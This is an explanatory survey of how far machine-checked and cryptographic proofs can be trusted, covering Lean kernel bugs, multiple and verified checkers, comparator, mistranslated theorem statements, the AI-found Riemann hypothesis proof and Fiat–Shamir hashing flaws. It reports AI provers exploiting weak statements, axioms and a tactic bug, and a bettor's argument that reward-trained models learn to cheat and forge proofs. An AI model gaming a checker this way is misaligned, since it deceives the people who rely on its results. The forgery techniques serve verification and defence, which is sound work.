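The developers of Lean (2026) had argued in a June presentation that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, but the kernels did not disagree on the Collatz proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, cited this as a reason to doubt the whole approach, comparing it to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

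That verdict came on 30 July, but contrary evidence soon followed. On 1 August, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional kernel mistakes that OpenAI's system had helped find. It later rejected both false proofs based on the equality bug, though it accepted the one based on the faulty test for propositions. In these cases people already knew the proofs were false when they ran nanoda, so the results show that it can catch forgeries but not that it has ever exposed an unsuspected one.

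The case for several checkers is strongest if their errors are independent, but this is doubtful even without an adversary, because people who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran every program on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than independent errors would have produced.

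Checkers for Lean show a similar pattern. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site, ran 36 of them on 97 invalid proofs in a round in progress in late November 2026. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but nine checkers accepted at least one, and six of those nine accepted the same one. Some of this overlap has an obvious cause, since the six include two variants of one program and a pair whose names suggest a common origin. The tests focus on known trouble spots, so they do not measure how often checkers share unknown bugs.

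Checkers are not independent where they share code. Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same nested-type bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part from the kernel. A forger therefore needed only two bugs to pass the official kernel, lean4lean and the old nanoda.

Even if their errors are fully independent, two checkers protect less against a deliberate forger, who searches for bugs, than against accidental errors. If finding a usable bug takes 100 hours per checker, finding one in each takes about 200 hours, not 10,000, because search times add while the probabilities of accidental errors multiply.

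The forger must still fit both bugs into a single proof. Putting the two tricks side by side would fail, because each checker would reject the one designed for the other. The forger therefore needs a step that one checker ignores and the other wrongly accepts, as in the Collatz case, or a mistake that both share. This is why de Moura still recommends a second checker, provided that users keep it up to date. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) give the same advice to anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs. Updates matter because forgers can learn from a published fix where every older copy is weak.

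### Smaller kernels and verified checkers

A lecture at ITP School 2023 distinguished two ways to limit the code that users must trust. In the de Bruijn approach, which Lean follows, the system produces a complete proof that a simple, separate program can check. In the LCF approach, which Isabelle and HOL Light follow, "theorem" is a protected data type. The programming language lets only a few functions, one for each basic rule of inference, create a theorem. The system doesn't need to store a proof, because a theorem's existence shows that it was derived by those rules.

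Paulson prefers the LCF approach, but his larger objection in the 2026 essay is to how much Lean and Rocq put into their kernels. Both kernels include rules for inductive types. In set theory or simpler type theories, users can construct these types from a few basic axioms and prove that they behave as expected. This is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake cannot create a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, and admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

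De Moura considers exported proofs an advantage because the kernel can check them in a separate process, away from untrusted code. A protected data type depends on the language to keep out hostile code running alongside it. The two positions are compatible, since a system could export proofs and also keep inductive types out of the kernel. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models, announced in August, is a step toward that. It rebuilds any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves the expected rules as ordinary theorems. It also caught both false proofs based on the equality bug.

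A checker can also come with a proof of its own correctness. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle's machine code produces is true in the standard interpretation of its logic. This guarantee assumes that HOL4 checked the proof correctly, that the description of the processor is accurate, and that a set theory strong enough to interpret the logic is consistent.

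Lean4lean is meant to provide a similar guarantee for Lean 4 through a formal description of Lean's logic and a proof that the checker follows it. When the Collatz bug came to light, the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks that trying to complete this part would have revealed the bug, because nobody could have proved the faulty code correct. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI was rumoured in December to have completed the theory behind lean4lean, but that nobody had published the result.

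Breitner did not want to wait, and at the end of July asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, so that every accepted proof would come with its own guarantee even if nobody had verified the checker. It could process a large part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Breitner then turned to con-leche, a checker written in Lean with a single proof that covers everything it accepts. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to help check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

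The proof about con-leche shows that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, where each type corresponds to a set and each proof to a member of the matching set. False corresponds to the empty set. Since the empty set has no members, con-leche cannot accept a proof of False.

De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out what this result leaves open:

- The official Lean kernel checked the proof. A soundness bug there could in principle have let a wrong proof through, although anyone can recheck it with another kernel.
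- The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
- Lean's compiler and runtime turn con-leche into a working program, and a bug in either could still lead to a wrong verdict.

To address the last of these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both the Lean and the Rust compiler or runtime, so a user who runs both checkers is well protected against such bugs. Using two checkers makes more sense here than in the Collatz case, because a proof already covers their shared algorithm and the remaining risk is in software with different origins. In the Kernel Arena,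 neither checker accepted any of the 97 invalid proofs, but each declined to process three of them and six valid ones.

Although con-leche is verified, it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has shipped with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command can run all of them.

### How long could a forgery last?

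Few people in this debate expect Lean to be free of bugs, but they disagree about whether a false proof could go undetected once experts take an interest in it. In September 2026 two specialists bet $256 on the question. One had about eight years' experience with formal verification and a background in cybersecurity, and the other wrote and reviewed Lean metaprograms for a living. The first wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof and at least two experienced Lean programmers need 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The proof must attract discussion, for example by claiming a significant result, and must pass comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement.

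The bettor who expects this to happen points to how companies train AI models. Lean clearly accepts or rejects each proof, so it is an attractive source of rewards, and models trained on automatic rewards have repeatedly learned to cheat. As models improve, their cheating should become harder to spot. The bettor also suspects, without evidence, that OpenAI's models may have found some of the reported bugs while trying to earn rewards rather than in a deliberate search.

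The other bettor also expects more soundness bugs and expects models to exploit them, but doubts that the results will withstand inspection. Code that bypasses Lean's normal processing is distinctive and hard to disguise. An exported proof is inert data, so investigators can load it into a clean copy of Lean and examine it in many ways without running the author's code. A forged declaration that passes the kernel may still fail when someone prints it and reads it back in, as the one in the Collatz proof did. This bettor worries more about a small trick buried in an enormous proof, and admits to having thought less about wrong theorem statements.

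Breitner's experience supports the more relaxed view for now. As of December, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. This carries some weight because Breitner was closely involved in the response to the summer's bugs. But outsiders cannot see most of what happens when companies train their models, and a successful forgery would have gone unnoticed.

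The Collatz case is a less reassuring precedent because of the size of new proofs. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took around 20 years of human labour and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and says that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to that size. Nobody can read that much code, so investigators would have to rely on automated searches for suspicious steps and on the verified checkers.

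Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, treats Lean's acceptance of a proof as important evidence, but only after tests that rule out the known ways to cheat. It rejects both the view that a Lean proof settles the matter and the view that soundness bugs have made Lean's acceptance nearly worthless. Its example is the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three because of a sign error, none of which came with Lean code. In November, nobody had yet applied the tests systematically to the OpenAI papers.

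## Checking a proof submitted by an untrusted author

Even a kernel without a single bug certifies only that a proof establishes its formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement is the theorem the author claims to have proved. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who wrote the November post on Xena, suggests asking four questions about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. The website Artificial Wasteland, in *The Footprint Moved*, reprinted them before applying them to its own proofs. In substance, they are:

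1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

A verified kernel helps only with the last question.

### Formal statements that miss the intended theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* if *n* is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right, in which *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the formal statement is false: if *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still compiles it because a statement can be compiled without being proved.

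A sound kernel will never accept a proof of this false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, so someone who honestly tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake. But its negation has a correct one-line proof, which a reader who looked only at the statement's name could mistake for a disproof of the real theorem. Mistakes can also make a statement too easy, for example by leaving out the hard case, and then a correct proof of the statement doesn't establish the intended theorem.

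A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the zero at once, but such errors are much harder to see when a statement's meaning depends on thousands of lines of definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups, and a formal statement has to define every entry. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof whose statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. A mistake in one of them could change the theorem without changing the text of the final statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

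Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a reasonable argument against many errors, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But it doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a trivial proof.

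A long proof doesn't make its statement harder to check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but its statement matches the one in Mathlib. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, Mathlib's maintainers have checked that its versions of famous theorems and conjectures are correct translations. If Mathlib doesn't state the claimed theorem, a Lean expert needs to check the translation.

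### How often statements go wrong

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such errors in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Its automated tools examined 10,318 problems across 13 released versions and produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the tools certified a serious defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy.

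These figures don't give an error rate. Many of the versions are copies of one another, so the same defect can appear several times, and an ordinary warning may be a false alarm. One collection, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 certified defects, apparently because its files often declare axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A solver can cite an axiom instead of proving the claim.

Many of the other warnings concern arithmetic. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers. Subtracting 3 from the natural number 2 and then adding 3 therefore gives 3 instead of 2. The tools found 1,518 places where a formula might divide by zero and 796 where a subtraction might be cut off at 0.

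One CombiBench problem had contradictory assumptions. It described a number *N* as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number, including 0, be a period. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could meet this requirement. A prover could therefore prove the formal statement from the contradiction without doing any combinatorics.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified faults to see how defects affect scores. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Faults can also raise scores. When the researchers tested provers on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, the provers did worse on a corrected version that replaced statements that were too weak. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error,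 and they may partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

An AI prover can exploit a weak statement of a problem without knowing what the problem meant. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of open problems. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, which people noticed only when Aristotle found a trivial proof.

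Language models can help find mismatches, but they can't settle them. On 92 problems chosen because their errors were already known, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of the errors it reported were real. It was much better at noticing a missing condition than at judging whether a formula preserved the intended meaning. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to decide what the original problem meant.

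Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than a reader might assume. OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code, and Buzzard counted about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. The code is evidence for that corollary, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but not for the conjecture as a whole.

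### From a clean build to a kernel replay

How much checking a proof needs depends partly on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For everyday work by honest authors, the marks Lean's editor shows beside a proved theorem are enough. Stronger checks are available for proofs from untrusted authors.

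The most basic check is to build the whole project from its source code. This catches broken proofs and missing files, but Lean only checks files that are part of the build, so an author could leave out the file with the main theorem. Building also runs the author's code, which could in principle delete the user's files. Buzzard used a sandbox, a closed-off environment, for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

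A report of success during a build can also be wrong. Lean had a bug, fixed in version 4.20.0, that let one tactic report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the normal way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug.

The next check is to have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses at most three: the axiom of choice, a rule that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, and a rule for treating related objects as equal. If the list contains any other axiom, the author may have skipped part of the proof or assumed the conclusion. The list gives less protection against code written to deceive, because the author's metaprograms may have interfered with the Lean session that prints it.

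A replay detects some kinds of interference by the author's metaprograms. A separate program reads the compiled files and sends every definition and theorem through the kernel again, without running those metaprograms. This would catch a false theorem that a metaprogram had inserted without the kernel checking it. But Lean loads compiled files directly into memory, so an author might alter a file to attack the program that reads it.

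Even a proof that passes all these checks may prove something other than the claimed theorem. Lean's syntax is so flexible that an author can redefine the natural numbers, or addition, and then state a theorem that looks exactly like Fermat's. The proof might be valid and use only the standard axioms. To catch this, someone has to compare the theorem with a statement that the author could not change.

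### Comparator

Comparator is a tool that makes this comparison and checks the proof at the same time. Lean's developers wrote it for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems submit mathematical proofs, and Lean now includes it as a command. The documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, describes a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. The person who wants the proof writes a trusted file, called the challenge, which states the theorem but leaves out the proof. This file imports only trusted code, such as Mathlib. The author supplies a second file, the solution, with the same theorem and a proof.
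2. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data. It then does the same with the solution. Code in the sandbox can read other files but can write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder.
3. Comparator looks up every definition that the challenge's statement uses and confirms that the solution has the same one. This includes the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.
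4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel. The user can also have nanoda check it.

The export is inert data, so a metaprogram can run arbitrary code while the solution is being built but can't run during the final check. Comparator also avoids loading the compiled files that make an ordinary replay risky.

If the user compiles the solution outside the sandbox before the check, its code could replace the theorem in the challenge with an easier one, so the documentation tells users not to do this. The documented guarantee also assumes that the sandbox works and that the kernel is correct. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two checkers has to be correct.

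That last assumption failed in July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof could be exploited even through comparator. Using more kernels reduces this risk, and Lean's command for running several of them works in a sandbox. De Moura explains that the command's strictest mode adds a version of the official kernel with special memory protection, which stops if something corrupts its memory, since continuing might produce a wrong answer.

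Checking a proof with more kernels will not correct a mistake in the challenge. If the person who writes the challenge makes Buzzard's mistake about zero, comparator will check the proof against the wrong statement. Comparator also needs human help when a challenge asks the author to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose someone asks whether a conjecture is true and expects the answer "true" or "false". The author could give the conjecture itself as the answer, then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, because the definition has the right type and the proof is valid. The documentation requires a further check for all challenges that ask for a definition.

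### The Riemann hypothesis proof

In November 2026 Lean users had to apply these methods to a proof that nobody could read. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, except certain well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. The zeros give detailed information about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, or modules.

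Mathematicians had no paper to compare the code with. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code contained no comments and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Mathematicians therefore couldn't judge the proof in the usual way, by following its reasoning.

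A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and explained how it met each of Buzzard's four criteria. The first was the easiest to meet, because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had examined. The definition requires any complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or a negative even integer. The negative even integers are the well-understood zeros, and 1 is excluded because the zeta function is undefined there, although Lean has to assign it a value. Unlike the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, this statement did not depend on new definitions in the author's code.

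For the second criterion, dozens of people compiled the project and obtained the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the other checks with Claude Code. The results below come from his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four related results, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

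| Check | Result | Forgery it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all modules | All 175,187 compiled without errors | A proof with broken or missing parts |
| Compare Mathlib's compiled files with the official ones | All 8,322 identical | A secretly altered definition in Mathlib |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones | An assumed conclusion or a skipped proof |
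| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted | A theorem inserted without a kernel check |
| Match the five theorems with a trusted file | All matched | A different theorem that looks the same |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda and con-leche | Both accepted it | A proof that works only because of a bug in the official kernel |

On the first day, code that ran during the build could still have reached outside the project and affected the result. Maier reports that volunteers ruled this out with a second build in a sandbox cut off from the network and the rest of the machine. The second build produced an identical export.

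The third criterion was that the code prove the right statement. Volunteers wrote a short file that stated the Riemann hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate matching mode in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. Using two tools guarded against a bug in either one, but not against an error in Mathlib's definition, so the check also depended on the experts' earlier reading of that definition.

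To meet the fourth, the communities relied on several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, whose formal proofs also address the fear that Lean's logic might be flawed. All the checkers worked on the inert export. Using different checkers mattered because, according to Maier, some of the code skipped the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The false Collatz disproof had done something similar, but skipping these checks is harmless if the kernel is sound.

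A few runs ended without a verdict. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 couldn't check the export because they didn't support one type it used, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Five modules hit a time limit in lean4lean and passed once he raised it. These were failures of completeness, and no checker found anything wrong with the proof.

The communities' statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier describes its runs on the export as unfinished the next morning. This discrepancy mattered little for the verdict, because the official kernel had already accepted every module in the replay and four other kernels had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also repeated the compilation, axiom list, replay and nanoda check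 on computers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, written with Claude. The compact edition had about 76,000 lines in 794 modules, which made a complete comparator run practical. Rubinstein finished one the next day, after five hours. It confirmed that the five statements matched the trusted file, and all six kernels accepted the proof. The Waterloo computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

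Mathematicians are still working out why the proof works. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. Its second version, dated 22 November, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions. The guide doesn't fully prove any of them, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those steps.

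## Cryptographic proofs and the source of the verifier's challenges

Lean's kernels had to check every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but cryptographers build checkers that do far less work. These checkers send the prover a few random challenges about a long computation, and a prover whose claim is false will almost certainly fail at least one. The checker's code can be entirely public because reading it doesn't reveal challenges it hasn't drawn yet. The guarantee fails if the prover can learn the challenges too early, and programmers have let this happen many times.

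### Freivalds's test

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example in the 1970s. A prover claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, gives a third matrix *C*. If each has 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary way of computing the product takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds's checker avoids this:

1. It receives *C* from the prover.
2. It tosses a coin for each column of *C* and writes the results as a vector *r* of 0s and 1s.
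3. It computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and accepts if this equals *Cr*.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes one multiplication for each entry in the matrix, so the whole test takes at most three million. *Cr* adds up the columns of *C* for which the coin came up 1, and *A*(*Br*) adds up the same columns of the true product.

Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover submits a *C* with 51 in place of 50. The checker is equally likely to draw any of four vectors:

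| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The wrong matrix passes with probability 1/2, and no wrong matrix of any size has a higher chance. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* contains some nonzero entry *d*. The checker accepts only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. Once the coins for all the other columns have been tossed, the entry of *Dr* in the same row as *d* is some number *s* if the coin for *d*'s column gives 0, and *s* + *d* if it gives 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one is zero, and the checker rejects on at least one result of that toss. Twenty rounds with fresh coins reduce the chance of passing to at most 2<sup>−20</sup>, or one in 1,048,576.

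This bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one a forger designed after studying the code. But it assumes the checker draws *r* after receiving *C*. If *r* is always (1, 0), the checker only tests the first column, and a forger can write anything in the second. A longer fixed list has the same weakness. If the matrix has more than 20 columns, a forger who knows 20 vectors in advance can find an error that all 20 miss.

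### Public coins

Freivalds's test is a short interactive proof, a conversation in which the checker tosses coins and the prover tries to convince it of a claim. Longer proofs usually repeat three steps: the prover sends a message that commits it to certain values, the checker sends a random challenge, and the prover responds. In a public-coin protocol, the checker reveals each coin as soon as it tosses it. Freivalds's test works this way, and revealing *r* is safe because the prover can't change *C* afterwards. The protocol for telling two networks apart, described in the first section, uses private coins because the checker must hide which network it picked.

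Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that any claim that has an interactive proof with private coins also has one with public coins, and that the public version needs at most two more rounds.

This method lets the checker test whether two networks differ in structure without keeping a secret. It relies on how many labelled copies the networks have between them. Suppose each network has six points and no internal symmetry. Six labels can go on six points in 720 ways, so each network has 720 differently labelled copies. If the networks have the same structure, they share the same 720 copies, and if they differ, there are 1,440 in total. The checker publicly draws a random rule that sorts labelled networks into several thousand bins, then picks a bin at random. The prover must produce a copy that belongs in that bin and show how to relabel one of the original networks to get it.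 A prover with 1,440 copies succeeds almost twice as often as one with 720, so after enough repetitions the checker can tell the two cases apart.

The prover may need much more computing power in the public version, which also still depends on timing. The prover can see every coin, but only after the two networks are fixed, just as Freivalds's prover sees *r* only after submitting *C*.

### Replacing the coins with a hash

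A live conversation with a prover convinces only the checker who took part in it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that this is a problem for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, because thousands of computers may need to check the same transaction. Publishing a transcript would not convince the others, because the checker could have told the prover the challenges in advance.

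In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a solution in which the prover computes the challenge by applying a cryptographic hash function to the claim and its own first message. A hash function turns any data into a short, random-looking string, and a small change to the data gives a completely different string. For a matrix product, the prover would hash *A*, *B* and *C* together and use the result in place of coin flips to choose *r*. Anyone can repeat this calculation and check the proof. If a forger learns *r* and then changes *C* to fit it, the hash changes and so does *r*.

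Cryptographers prove this method sound in the random oracle model, in which the hash function is a black box that returns fresh random bits for each new input and the same answer for a repeated one. Each wrong *C* that the forger tries therefore gets its own independent challenge. If a wrong claim passes the interactive test with probability at most *ε*, a forger who makes *q* tries succeeds with probability at most *qε*.

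The factor *q* matters because the forger makes these tries in private. Twenty rounds of Freivalds's test are enough when the checker picks the random challenges, but under Fiat–Shamir a forger needs only about a million tries on average to find a false proof that passes. With 128 rounds, a forger who makes 2<sup>50</sup> tries succeeds with probability at most 2<sup>−78</sup>. The result is an argument in the sense of the first section, because false proofs exist but take too long to find.

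Protocols with several rounds need more care. In *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov discuss a protocol in which a forger has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each challenge. If a live checker issues 128 challenges one after another, the forger's chance of passing them all is 2<sup>−128</sup>. Under Fiat–Shamir, the forger can retry each round until it passes before moving on to the next, which takes about two tries per round, or about 256 in all. Running the 128 repetitions in parallel, with one hash over all the first messages, prevents this round-by-round retrying.

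### When the hash leaves something out

The programmer must hash everything the prover can choose. Suppose the matrix checker computes *r* from *A* and *B* but not *C*. The forger then knows *r* before choosing *C*, just as if the checker always used (1, 0). This weakness remains even if the hash function is excellent and the test itself is correct, because the challenge does not depend on *C*, the value being tested.

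In 2022 Trail of Bits found this fault in several libraries and called it Frozen Heart. The following year Quang Dao and colleagues surveyed open-source code and found 36 faulty implementations across 12 proof systems. They showed that one of these faults could have let an attacker create unlimited currency on a platform for private transactions. Older examples include the electronic voting systems Helios and sVote, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A forger often can't choose every detail of the false claim, because part of it comes out looking random. But a payment normally contains a random number, so this restriction may not prevent a forged payment.

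Nguyen and colleagues also found that the SnarkJS library hashed only the prover's latest message. The fault lasted from May 2021 to May 2023. Nearly 5,400 projects on GitHub used the library, but no resulting losses are known.

Even if a program hashes every value, two different lists can lead to the same challenge if it joins the values ambiguously. For example, "12" followed by "3" gives the same text as "1" followed by "23". Nguyen and colleagues report that by mid-2023 this kind of fault affected libraries from Binance, Taurus and Thorchain that let several parties share control of a signing key. One dishonest party could have recovered the whole key from a single signature. The fix is to encode the values so that the result can be read in only one way.

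The problem persisted after these warnings. *Unfaithful claims*, by Sheoran and Wik of the security company OtterSec, describes the same kind of omission in six newer systems that prove a program ran correctly and produced a particular output. Most are zkVMs (zero-knowledge virtual machines), which are meant to do this without revealing the steps in between. Sheoran and Wik used the faults to forge proofs of impossible claims, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

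| System | What the hash left out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Intermediate totals supplied by the prover | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Totals for each part of the machine | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Program inputs, outputs and final state | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
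| Expander | Public inputs and the claimed result | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Results for memory reads, writes and table lookups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |

Each repair took only one or two lines of code. Sheoran and Wik blame the recurrence partly on academic papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to decide what to hash. In a system with many components, each component's programmer may assume that another component hashes a value. Programmers also want to hash less because hashing takes time. Tests with honest provers miss the omission, and random changes to a proof are very unlikely to produce a forgery.

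One safeguard is to send every message from the prover through a single channel that hashes it automatically. But this covers only messages in the proof. If the checker receives the public inputs separately, developers must still remember to hash them. Binius64 was designed around such a channel but did not hash its public inputs.

Later code changes can also make a correct checker faulty. In June 2026, a reorganisation of the code for Stwo, a proof system from the company StarkWare, removed a check on which an earlier audit had relied. An AI auditor found the resulting soundness bug soon afterwards and StarkWare fixed it, according to the blockchain company Axiom (not the Axiom behind the proof about finite simple groups). The earlier audit covered a July 2025 version without the bug, so it gave no assurance about the new code.

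### The Solana flaws

Solana, a large blockchain, had two faults of this kind in one program within two months. The program checked proofs for confidential transfers, which hide payment amounts. Outsiders can't see these amounts, so they depend on the proof to show that nobody has created money or spent more than they had.

A researcher using the name LonelySloth reported the first flaw on 16 April 2025, with a working demonstration. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) explains that the program had left some components of the proof out of the hash. An attacker could have created unlimited confidential tokens or withdrawn them from any account. Engineers patched the flaw, then found a similar problem elsewhere in the code that needed a second patch. By the evening of 18 April, operators with more than two thirds of the network's voting power had installed the patches.

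On 10 June, a researcher at the security company zkSecurity reported another missing component. It affected the proof Solana used to check the fee on a confidential transfer. This type of proof shows that at least one of two statements is true. The prover chooses part of the challenge, and the hash has to restrict that choice. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that an attacker could have falsified the encrypted fee and so created or destroyed tokens.

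This time, in addition to patching the flaw, the engineers disabled confidential transfers on 11 June and the whole proof program on 19 June, according to the Solana Foundation's second *Post Mortem* (2025). Any damage by then was unlikely to have been large, because almost nobody used confidential transfers. The issuers of several major stablecoins had prepared for the feature but had not enabled it for customers. The Foundation knew of no exploitation of either flaw.

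Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025) reports that a further audit, from 21 August to 23 September, found no high- or medium-severity flaws. This is encouraging, but auditors had also examined the program before April.

### Circuits that contain the hash

Proofs in the random oracle model have a deeper limitation, because they treat the hash function as an imaginary black box with no short description, when any real hash function is a short public program. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in the 1990s that some schemes are secure with the black box but insecure with every real hash function. Their examples, and a later one by Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai against Fiat–Shamir, were so artificial that designers mostly ignored them.

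Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov came closer to practice in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025). They studied a standard protocol for proving the output of a circuit, which is a computation written as a network of additions and multiplications. They showed how to build, for any hash function, a circuit for which a false output passes the check. The circuit contains a copy of the hash function, so it can compute the challenge used to check it. The attack works even if the programmer hashed everything correctly.

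They also showed that for every circuit, there is another that computes the same results but allows forgery. Users therefore can't tell whether a circuit is safe just from what it computes, because its safety also depends on how it is built.

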